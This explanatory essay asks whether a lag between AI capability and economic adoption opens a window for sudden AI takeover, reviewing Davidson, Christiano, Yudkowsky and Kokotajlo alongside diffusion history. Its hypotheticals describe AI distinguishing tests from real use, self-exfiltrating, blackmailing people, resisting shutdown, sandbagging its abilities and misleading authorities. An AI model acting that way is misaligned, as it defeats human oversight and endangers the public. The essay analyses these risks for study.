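# The gap between what AI could automate and what it has automated, as a window for sudden AI takeover

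## What do sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment each require?

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two main ways in which people could lose control of their future. In a sudden takeover, an AI system quickly seizes power against people's will. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and households hand work and decisions over to AI little by little, until people have hardly any influence left. A sudden takeover seems to require an AI capable of carrying it out, and perhaps nothing more, whereas gradual disempowerment seems to require AI at work in most of the economy. New technologies tend to spread years after they first work, so some researchers have concluded that there may be a period in which an AI could take over the world while people still do most jobs.

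Whether that follows depends on what exactly each threat requires, so the terms need some care.

*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that most faulty software is harmless in the long run because someone notices and fixes it, much as a carmaker recalls a bad model. The paper explains that a smarter system might be different because it could work out that behaving well during training, and for some time afterwards, is the best way to gain power later.

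In a *sudden takeover*, a misaligned AI or group of AIs seizes decisive control from people within days to months. Suppose a company trains a model to do AI research and runs thousands of copies internally before any public release (*internal deployment*). The copies pass every safety test because they can tell a test from real work. Over a few weeks, they copy themselves to computers elsewhere, break into the networks of power companies and armed forces, and bribe or blackmail the people whose help they need. When the company tries to shut the model down, neither it nor any government can, even though almost nobody outside the company has lost a job to the model yet.

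*Gradual disempowerment* is people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. It could happen without any AI system planning it. Over twenty years, firms in a country might replace clerks, then managers, then most other staff, because any firm that held back would lose business to one that didn't. Taxes on AI profits would come to fund the state in place of taxes on wages. Elections would continue, but a government that no longer depends on taxing its citizens' work would have little reason to listen to them. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes this last step explicitly.

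*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) collects several distinctions that other writers have drawn between kinds of loss of control. One is between decisive and accumulative loss of control, which differ in speed. Another is between active loss of control, where the AI works to undermine people, and passive loss of control, where people simply stop supervising it. Sudden takeover is decisive and active, while gradual disempowerment is accumulative and largely passive. An AI that schemes quietly for five years and then seizes control in a week is a mixed case. This report counts it as a sudden takeover because the definition goes by how long the seizure takes, not the preparation. "Loss of control" is also broader than either term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without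 any AI gaining it.

### Three dates

Talk about "when AI arrives" tends to run three dates together.

- The *capability date* is when AI could do most paid work.
- The *displacement date* is when AI actually does most paid work in place of people.
- The *takeover date* is when there is first a *takeover-capable AI*, meaning one that would probably succeed if it attempted a sudden takeover in the world as it then stands.

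The *diffusion lag* is the time between when a technology can do a job profitably and when it is widely used for that job. For the economy as a whole, it is the time between the capability date and the displacement date. The resulting *displacement gap* is the difference, at a given moment, between the work AI could displace and the work it has displaced. The *takeover window* is the time from the takeover date to the displacement date, if the takeover date comes first.

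In early 2026, neither the displacement date nor the takeover date seemed to have arrived. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, drew on evidence published before December 2025. It judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, although models had become better at telling tests from real use. It also found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

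In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people trying to prevent a takeover should focus less on the takeover itself than on the *point of no return*, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. That point could come when a dangerous system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a dangerous course.

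### What it means for AI to be able to do a job

The capability date is the hardest of the three to pin down, because almost any task is within reach of AI if someone spends long enough rebuilding the task around it. The most useful test comes from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study of how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Tom Davidson holds that AI can "readily" perform a task if two conditions are met:

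1. It would be profitable for organizations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI performs the task in practice.
2. They could finish those changes within one year if they made it one of their priorities.

Suppose an insurer could automate its claims desk, but only after four years of cleaning up old records. AI cannot readily perform that work, however well it scores on sample claims. It can if the cleanup would take eight months, even if the insurer hasn't started. The test therefore allows for ordinary setup work but doesn't count delays from reluctance, regulation and competing priorities, which separate the capability date from the displacement date. Davidson says in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that his measure counts what AI could automate, whether or not anyone has automated it.

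He also separates performing a task from automating it. Automating a task requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. His example in the full *Takeoff speeds report* is that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. A single brilliant and very expensive system could perform the task but not automate it. Replacing the workforce requires enough copies to automate its tasks, but it's much less obvious that a takeover would need so many.

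To say that AI can do some percentage of all tasks, one needs a way to weigh proofreading against surgery. Davidson weights each task by the wages people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = (dollars people earn while doing that task) ÷ (dollars people earn doing anything)

In a hypothetical economy of two people, a support agent earns $40,000 and spends half her time on routine letters, and a lawyer earns $160,000 and spends a tenth of his time on them. Routine letters take up 30% of the hours worked, but their weight is ($20,000 + $16,000) ÷ $200,000, or 18%. The weights are kept at 2020 wages because a task's price tends to fall once machines do it. With up-to-date weights, the automated share of the economy could seem to shrink as automation advanced.

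From here on, "most work" means half of all paid work, weighted by wages in this way. This threshold is arbitrary, as Davidson concedes his own 20% starting point is. It is also a bit stricter than his measure, which covers only cognitive tasks and so includes the thinking in a plumber's job but not the pipe-fitting.

Davidson himself lists weaknesses in the measure. The share of tasks that AI could perform is hard to observe, and the list of tasks keeps changing as new kinds of work appear. In 2023 he tried to estimate the share from revenue. He noted that estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, while 1% of the world's cognitive work would be worth around $500 billion, and inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of that work. But revenue reflects how much AI is used, so his inference assumes that the displacement gap is small, which is the point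 in dispute.

### One occupation: customer support

Several steps separate a working technology from a lost job. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the view that AI will spread slowly like other technologies, lists four: invention, innovation (turning the invention into a product), adoption, and diffusion (changing processes, organizations and laws to suit it). In a set of slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches similar stages with different measures: benchmarks for inventions, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. These measures can give very different pictures. According to one now-dated estimate in the slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

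Customer support is a good example of how the steps can happen separately, because it is one of the first occupations where AI has clearly begun to replace people.

Generative AI gained the **capability** for call center work only recently. Before that, it "wasn't good enough to move the needle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026). The research firm Forrester now points to companies where AI handles most inquiries, such as Heathrow Airport (90% of travelers' inquiries) and the finance app Rocket Money (68%), as reported in destinationCRM's *AI Agents to Automate Half of Customer Service Jobs by 2030*. These are showcase customers, and handling an inquiry is a looser standard than settling it, but the technology evidently works for routine questions.

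Companies can then **purchase** AI tools quickly. Executives feel pressure to show that they are embracing AI, and salespeople at several technology companies told reporters that they routinely pitch their tools as a way to cut labor costs.

**Reorganization** is slower. Forrester's Kate Leggett expects that some contact centers will never reach the automation rates her firm projects, because they haven't cleaned up their data or processes (TechTarget, *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*). Where managers do reorganize, they often give people different work. The research firm Gartner (2026) reported in April that 85% of customer service leaders were expanding the duties of their human agents, and 31% had carried out or were planning layoffs because of AI through early 2027.

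**Job loss** comes last and is uneven. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025, 20% had cut staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. In a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, 21% had made cuts, averaging 16.7% of the workforce (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). If all the firms were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined staff. Some large companies have reduced staff much more. At Microsoft, someone with knowledge of the company's operations said, the customer service workforce has shrunk by about a fifth over the past few years, to roughly 40,000 people.

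Even these figures are an uncertain measure of what AI has done. A Gartner analyst attributed most of the recent cuts partly to wider economic conditions, and Gartner (2026) predicted that half the companies that blamed AI for their cuts would rehire for similar work by 2027. The worldwide totals are also disputed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, with year-on-year falls in each of the last eight quarters and in no earlier quarter back to 2009. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call centers are still growing fast. Employment could grow in one country while falling worldwide, but Revelio Labs says the decline hits lower-income countries, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

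So a date for "AI replacing customer support" could be off by years, depending on which step someone has in mind. Forecasts can blur these steps too. The Los Angeles Times and destinationCRM appear to describe the same Forrester projection for 2030, but the Times reports almost half of roles "impacted" and destinationCRM reports nearly half of jobs lost.

### The argument

With the terms fixed, the claim is short:

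1. A sudden takeover needs only a capable enough misaligned AI.
2. Gradual disempowerment needs society to adopt AI so widely that it displaces people from most work.
3. Therefore, if adoption trails capability by years, there will be a takeover window, and during it sudden takeover is the threat to fear.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme version. Because of regulation, AI has almost no economic impact until a misaligned system forcibly disempowers humanity, so people watching the economy would see no warning.

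The conclusion depends on an assumption about timing that the premises leave out. There is a lag between when AI could do most work and when it does, but that lag doesn't determine when AI becomes able to take over. If AI could do most work in 2030 and did it by 2040, an AI able to take over in 2032 would have an eight-year window, while one that arrived in 2042 would have none.

The word "only" in the first premise is doubtful. An AI sealed in a single computer can do nothing, however clever it is. It needs access to networks, money, people and machines, and it is unclear how much of that access comes with internal deployment and how much comes only once society has put AI to use. Even after a takeover, an AI would still depend on the people it had overpowered until it was *self-sufficient*, meaning that it had the robots, power plants and chip factories to maintain and copy itself if every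 human died.

The doubt about the second premise is whether losing jobs means losing influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the simple version, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, this pushes people out of viable jobs, and people who can't support themselves lose their autonomy. But people might keep their jobs and still lose their influence, if those who run companies and governments come to defer to AI. They might also lose their jobs and keep some influence. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that even if wages vanish, some people will still own capital and earn income from it, so he expects power to concentrate in a few human hands unless the AI is also misaligned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios leave out how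 societies adopt technology. If that criticism is right, gradual disempowerment is further off than its proponents suppose, and the window, if there is one, is longer.

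## Why did some researchers expect takeover before the economy changed?

The idea came out of a dispute about *takeoff*, the transition from AI having a little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. But the research group AI Impacts notes that people were generally vague about what would count as a takeoff having happened.

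In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic statistics to judge whether a takeoff is slow. It is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. World output currently grows around 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

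He expected that it would. The word "slow" is a little misleading, since he thought a slow takeoff would mean AI changing the world sooner. He expected the slow part to be the last stretch, from merely very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI.

### Christiano: weaker AI would already have changed everything

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would still transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. He guessed that years would pass between AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year and AI that could raise it to 100%.

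Investors would have a strong incentive to fund less powerful AI first. If one company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months. Christiano thought the delay in deploying AI would also shrink gradually, because current AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be fast, and AI in between should take an intermediate amount of time.

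If he is right, any takeover window is likely to be short, because by the time an AI is capable of takeover, weaker systems will have spread through much of the economy and governments will have had a few years to notice that something strange is happening. But his test measures output rather than jobs. AI could double the world's output by doing new work while people keep their old jobs, so growth could explode well before the displacement date.

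Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about 30%, and he accepted that nuclear weapons were a large exception to the rule that useful technologies follow earlier ones that are nearly as useful.

### Yudkowsky: the economy would stay on trend until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since at least 2008 that AI could become superintelligent very quickly, wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021 and then debated Christiano in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), probably contains the starkest statement of the view that takeover would come before economic change.

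Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect 3,000% either. His main prediction was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone died.

Much of his reasoning is about bureaucracy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would change very little. He thought the same of houses and aircraft, where regulations account for much of the cost, and of translation, because flawless translation software wouldn't persuade countries to open their borders to foreign workers. AI would keep improving with little effect on the economy until one system was capable enough to get around these barriers without anybody's permission. A system that could do that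 could also take over, so the first AI to have a really large effect on the economy would also end it.

His example was self-driving cars. The company that built the fatal AI could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would normally have approved the car.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how solid the barriers are. Christiano said AI could help people build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that regulators all over the developed world make the same mistakes with remarkable consistency. Christiano also pointed out that a few adopters could have a large economic effect. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined a future in which Google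 and its peers might make up 10–20% of it.

Christiano has the stronger case in this exchange, at least on the narrow question of whether AI could have large effects before a takeover. The barriers are high in medicine and construction but low in software. Yudkowsky more or less granted this when he said that, if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI revenue, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants. He also said that trillions of dollars of investment in AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and the investment boom since counts somewhat against him. But a boom in a few industries falls far short of AI doing most paid work, and Yudkowsky's barriers only have to hold across half the economy for a takeover window to exist.

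Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. So he too accepted that a long delay in adoption could lead to a sudden change, but he doubted that AI developers would delay.

### Other reasons for a sudden break

Besides pointing to bureaucracy, Yudkowsky argued that a misaligned AI would have reasons to keep its effects small. If it could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators, it would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore lead a system that had behaved well to attack.

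*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with invented numbers. An AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity and thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. Its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent than it is and wait a year. During that year the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow, and people looking at the statistics would conclude that AI wasn't very powerful yet.

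A displacement gap can also arise because a system is hiding its abilities, which is more worrying than slow adoption because nobody can measure the gap. When an insurer hasn't yet installed a capable system, at least someone knows that the system is capable.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI itself would improve in jumps. He said that chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron sets off slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more. He expected the dangerous system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale at the time.

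Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies will be trying hard to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss easy improvements. He also argued that if a prototype could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and would have done so first.

If Christiano is right that AI improves smoothly, and Yudkowsky is right that regulation keeps it out of most industries, then AI would become dangerous gradually while the economy hardly changed. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Bottlenecks and deployment decisions affect impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff. The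 argument for a takeover window needs only a slow impact takeoff and an AI that eventually becomes capable enough, so it doesn't require the sudden jumps in capability that Yudkowsky argued for using chimpanzees and reactors.

The debate settled little, because the two men's predictions were nearly the same for every year before the last one. They later found something to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the mid-2020s. Yudkowsky thought this a bit more likely than Christiano did. Even Alexander hadn't worked out how that connected to the rest of the argument. He concluded in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano was more likely to be right but that people should move toward Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about four percentage points after the debate.

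### How much warning would a slow takeoff give?

A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test might not look slow to the people living through it. Some years after the essay, a critic argued that AI could improve gradually without having a major effect on the economy until it was about to become transformative. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, total output looks normal until AI is nearly as large as the rest.

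Christiano answered with a simple model. Assume that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is just the two added together:

total output = human output + AI output

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01.

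| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the following year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% |

Going from 1.01 to 2 is very slightly less than a doubling. But human output would also grow a little over those four years, and growth of about a third of a percent a year is enough to make the total double, so the takeoff would count as slow.

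The model is right on the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, so small changes to it can change the result. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when the total is 1.5. Total output has then grown by only 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output instead grows by a factor of 2.5 every year, total output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, and the takeoff is slow by a wide margin. Christiano's test can therefore give opposite results for two worlds that would feel much the same to live in.

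In both cases, the warning is brief. In the tripling world, the economy would have an ordinary year of growth, then a surprisingly good one, then two years of faster growth than any large economy has ever had. If an AI capable of takeover appeared during the first three of those four years, people would still be producing at least three quarters of everything. Christiano's argument implies that weaker AI would have transformed a good deal by then, but it doesn't rule out a takeover window of a few years.

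Christiano thought the most important thing the model leaves out is that people and AI can produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. This raises output earlier and makes a slow takeoff more likely. Some of his critics think the effect is too small to matter, because once AI can do nearly all of a job, the remaining human part mostly slows the work down.

Output statistics can also fail to show how powerful AI has become. Statisticians compare output over time using the price of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of that basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the rest. The basket now costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same money buys about twice as much. The second AI is far more powerful, but measured growth is only slightly higher.

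### Kokotajlo: two effects with different delays

In his essay against GDP as a metric, Kokotajlo had already attacked the growth test from another direction. He didn't need to assume that AI would improve in jumps or that regulators would block it. His point was that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI becoming more capable, and there is no particular reason for them to arrive together. They may need different capabilities, and each comes with its own delay:

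date of faster growth = date AI can speed up growth + time to put it to use

date of the point of no return = date AI can cause it + time for it to do so

For example, AI might become able to speed up the world economy in 2030, but companies might need six years to build the robots and factories, so growth would pick up in 2036. If AI capable of causing a point of no return arrived in 2032 and needed only a year to do so, that point would come in 2033, three years before growth picked up.

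Kokotajlo argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks the point of no return will come close to the date when economic growth speeds up. That seems right, but uncertainty about the two dates is no reason to think that either comes first, and he agreed that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. His view that the reverse order is more likely rests on a set of scenarios, of which four matter most here.

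- Politics and war may move faster than industry. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés needed about two years to conquer Mexico. The skills for winning power might also turn out to be easier for AI to learn than the skills for running an economy.
- One very expensive AI might be enough. AI has to be cheaper than people before it replaces them in most jobs. An AI that secretly guided a political faction could cost a million dollars a day to run and still be worth it.
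- An AI might only have to neutralize its opponents. Kokotajlo described these as a small group of researchers whom most powerful people already ignore. If the AI's safety training had failed, it would just need the authorities to believe that the training had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so anyway.
- Governments might hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might never go on sale, and the economy would miss out on it.

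The case of the expensive AI is the strongest of these because new AI capabilities tend to appear first in costly systems and get cheaper afterwards. An AI that costs a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, is far too expensive to replace an accountant but a small expense for a government. Davidson's distinction between performing a task and automating it applies here to seizing power. The scenario does assume that one system, or a few, could manage politics well enough, which is much harder to establish than the price.

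The scenario about neutralizing opponents is plausible but supports a weaker conclusion. An AI that persuades officials to relax has moved the world closer to a point of no return, but it hasn't taken power. People would still hold every office and do nearly every job, and they might change their minds. Some of Kokotajlo's other scenarios hardly involve an AI takeover. In one, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem. In another, humans cause a catastrophe themselves. These scenarios are good reasons not to rely on economic growth as a warning sign, but they don't show that a sudden takeover would come before AI displaces workers.

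Hoarding widens the displacement gap without making AI more capable, and it concentrates the most advanced systems inside a few institutions. Whether that helps a misaligned AI depends on how much those institutions let it do.

Kokotajlo also described a case in which Christiano's test would be falsely reassuring. A government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and people soon lose their chance to prevent disaster. But the economy changes gradually, because the AI is so expensive and must get around restrictions people have placed on it. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the test would count this as a slow takeoff.

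Christiano wasn't persuaded, and in a later conversation with Kokotajlo he argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy a new system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better system appeared. This is the right point to challenge, because Kokotajlo's argument depends on growth having a longer delay than takeover, and AI might shorten the delay for growth.

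### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on the graph he used, world output in 1700 was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth didn't accelerate sharply until about 1850. In his view, whose values and people would dominate the world was undecided in the year 1000 but more or less settled by 1700, well before any dramatic change in the economic statistics.

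A reader objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the countries doing the conquering. By the reader's figures, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% a year between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% a year was high by earlier standards. At that rate, a population doubles about every 500 years, so the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. The usual rough estimates are closer to 50-fold.

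Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, since those countries would speed up first. He replied that his figures were for output rather than population, and that they showed several earlier centuries with growth just as fast. He argued that an observer therefore could not have been confident that something new was happening until about 1700, when it was already too late. The reader then applied his account to modern growth rates. American output would double in 15 years and then again in 7. Things would become clearly crazy during the second doubling, but an observer would be sure that growth had changed for good only at the end of it. The reader didn't find that surprising and wondered whether they disagreed about anything.

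By the end, Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for scenarios in which economic growth and the point of no return happen far apart in time. He still considered those scenarios plausible.

The precedent supports only the modest claim that one group can gain a decisive advantage over others before world output gives a clear signal. It doesn't show that this can happen within months, as a sudden takeover would require, because Europeans took two centuries to get from the first conquests to their position in 1700. The evidence that the advantage came first is also weak, since historians' estimates of output and population that long ago are very rough. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the analogy and noted that it has no obvious counterpart to AI misalignment.

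### How their views have changed

Christiano has moved partway toward his critics' view. In the discussion that produced the tripling model, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was on scenarios that only just counted as fast by his test. He put less than 10% on the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky describes, and that probability had been falling.

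He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would bring in before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one counted speculative investment in AI.

After rereading his essay, Kokotajlo said he still stood by it and thought most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. In 2025 he and several coauthors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that he hasn't softened his view either.

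Researchers disagree partly because they expect powerful AI at different times. Christiano suggested that people who find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mostly expect transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thought the 2030s more likely. If superintelligence is ten or fifteen years away, weaker systems have time to spread through the economy and double it, but three years is probably too short, however useful those systems are, because most companies would still be deciding how to use them.

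## Why does adoption trail capability, and could AI shorten the delay?

Companies can take much longer than three years to put a working machine to use. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, didn't finish converting its network to automatic switching until 1978.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used AT&T's records to find out why automation took nearly 90 years. The company had plenty of money, made its own equipment and had tested automatic switches since the early 1900s, so a lack of money or technology doesn't explain the delay. It also had a strong motive to automate, because operators made up more than half of its workforce and it was running short of suitable recruits.

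### Redesign, equipment and resistance

Early telephone switches weren't good enough, but by 1917 they matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and dial reached 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, describes this as one of the largest automation investments in modern history.

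The hardest part was redesigning everything around the switch. Besides plugging in cables, an operator looked up numbers, timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who were having trouble. AT&T had to find another way to do each task. Callers had always asked for an exchange by name, so the company also needed a way to dial a name, and eventually matched letters to the numbers on the dial.

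The redesign required a lot of complementary investment. Each exchange needed new equipment and wiring, and sometimes a new building. Customers needed new telephones, numbers and directories, and lessons in how to dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a small model. A business has several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one task that they all share, such as connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

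cost = 1 − ½α(s + a) − βm

Here *s* is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if it hasn't, and *a* is the same for the activity's own task. *m* is 1 if the two tasks match (both manual or both automated) and 0 if they don't. α is how much automation saves, and β is how much the firm gains from using matching methods.

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doing everything manually costs 0.7. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.8, while automating both tasks lowers it to 0.3. A firm can therefore lose money by automating a task, even if the machine does that task more cheaply, unless it also changes the work connected to it.

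Factory electrification is the classic example of slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), summarizes the economist Paul David's findings on it. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners who electrified saved little at first. The large gains came once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

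Some technologies need no such redesign. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else on the farm, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without changing how they practiced. Both spread quickly. Some uses of AI also need no redesign, such as software that flags suspicious card payments.

Old equipment adds another delay. Suppose a factory owns a machine that costs $80,000 a year to run. A better one costs $60,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to pay off the purchase. A new factory would buy the better machine, since it would have to buy a machine either way. The existing factory would keep the old machine until it wore out.

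AT&T also had to persuade regulators to approve new prices, and its workers fought back. Newspapers reported the job losses as each city switched over, and union representatives confronted AT&T's executives at hearings in Congress. This doesn't seem to have slowed the company much. More than half of the network already had dial by around the time of the hearings, and Feigenbaum and Gross explain most of the remaining delay by cost. A network of 45,000 customers has more than a billion possible connections, so switches saved a lot of money in cities, but a small town could manage with a few operators. AT&T waited for the switches to improve and the towns to grow.

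A diffusion lag begins only when a machine can do the job profitably, so strictly speaking, that wait isn't one. AT&T first recommended the switches in 1917, and dial's share of the network passed half in the late 1930s, so the lag by that count was about 20 years.

### Rare failures and the cost of checking

Driverless taxis have been slow to develop for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of practice and correction, because each round has to be safe enough for public roads. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through a similar cycle, but it needed only a few hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human. Some problems also appear only in real use. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which once crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the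 night.

Even rare failures can require a person to supervise the system. A car that can drive itself 99.9% of the time still needs a driver if nobody can predict when the other 0.1% will come.

Much office work has the same problem, because someone has to check the result. Suppose a clerk takes 40 minutes to prepare a document. If an AI drafts it, he spends 15 minutes checking the draft and redoes the document himself if it's wrong. The average time per document is then 15 + 40*p* minutes, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% reduces the average from 25 minutes to 17. Removing the remaining errors would save only another two minutes.

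To save the last 15 minutes, the company has to stop checking. That makes sense only if

error rate × cost of a missed error < cost of checking

If checking a document costs $10 and a missed error costs $50,000, skipping the check saves money only when the AI is wrong less than once in 5,000 documents. AI could therefore improve for years with a modest effect on jobs, then replace most of the people doing a task soon after its error rate falls below that threshold.

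It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is reliable enough to use. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

Failures like this are one reason for regulation and lawsuits, which also delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications of machine learning that make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

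They also argue that caution can benefit companies. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. These cases are suggestive, but they involve only a handful of companies in one industry, where failures can kill people in public.

### How long do the delays last?

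Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped, or *logistic*, curve. Only a few people adopt it at first. Many more follow once they have seen it work, and growth slows when hardly anyone is left to adopt it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

share of users at time *t* = *L* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

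*L* is the share who eventually adopt the technology, *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when it reaches half of its final level, at *t* = −*a*/*b*.

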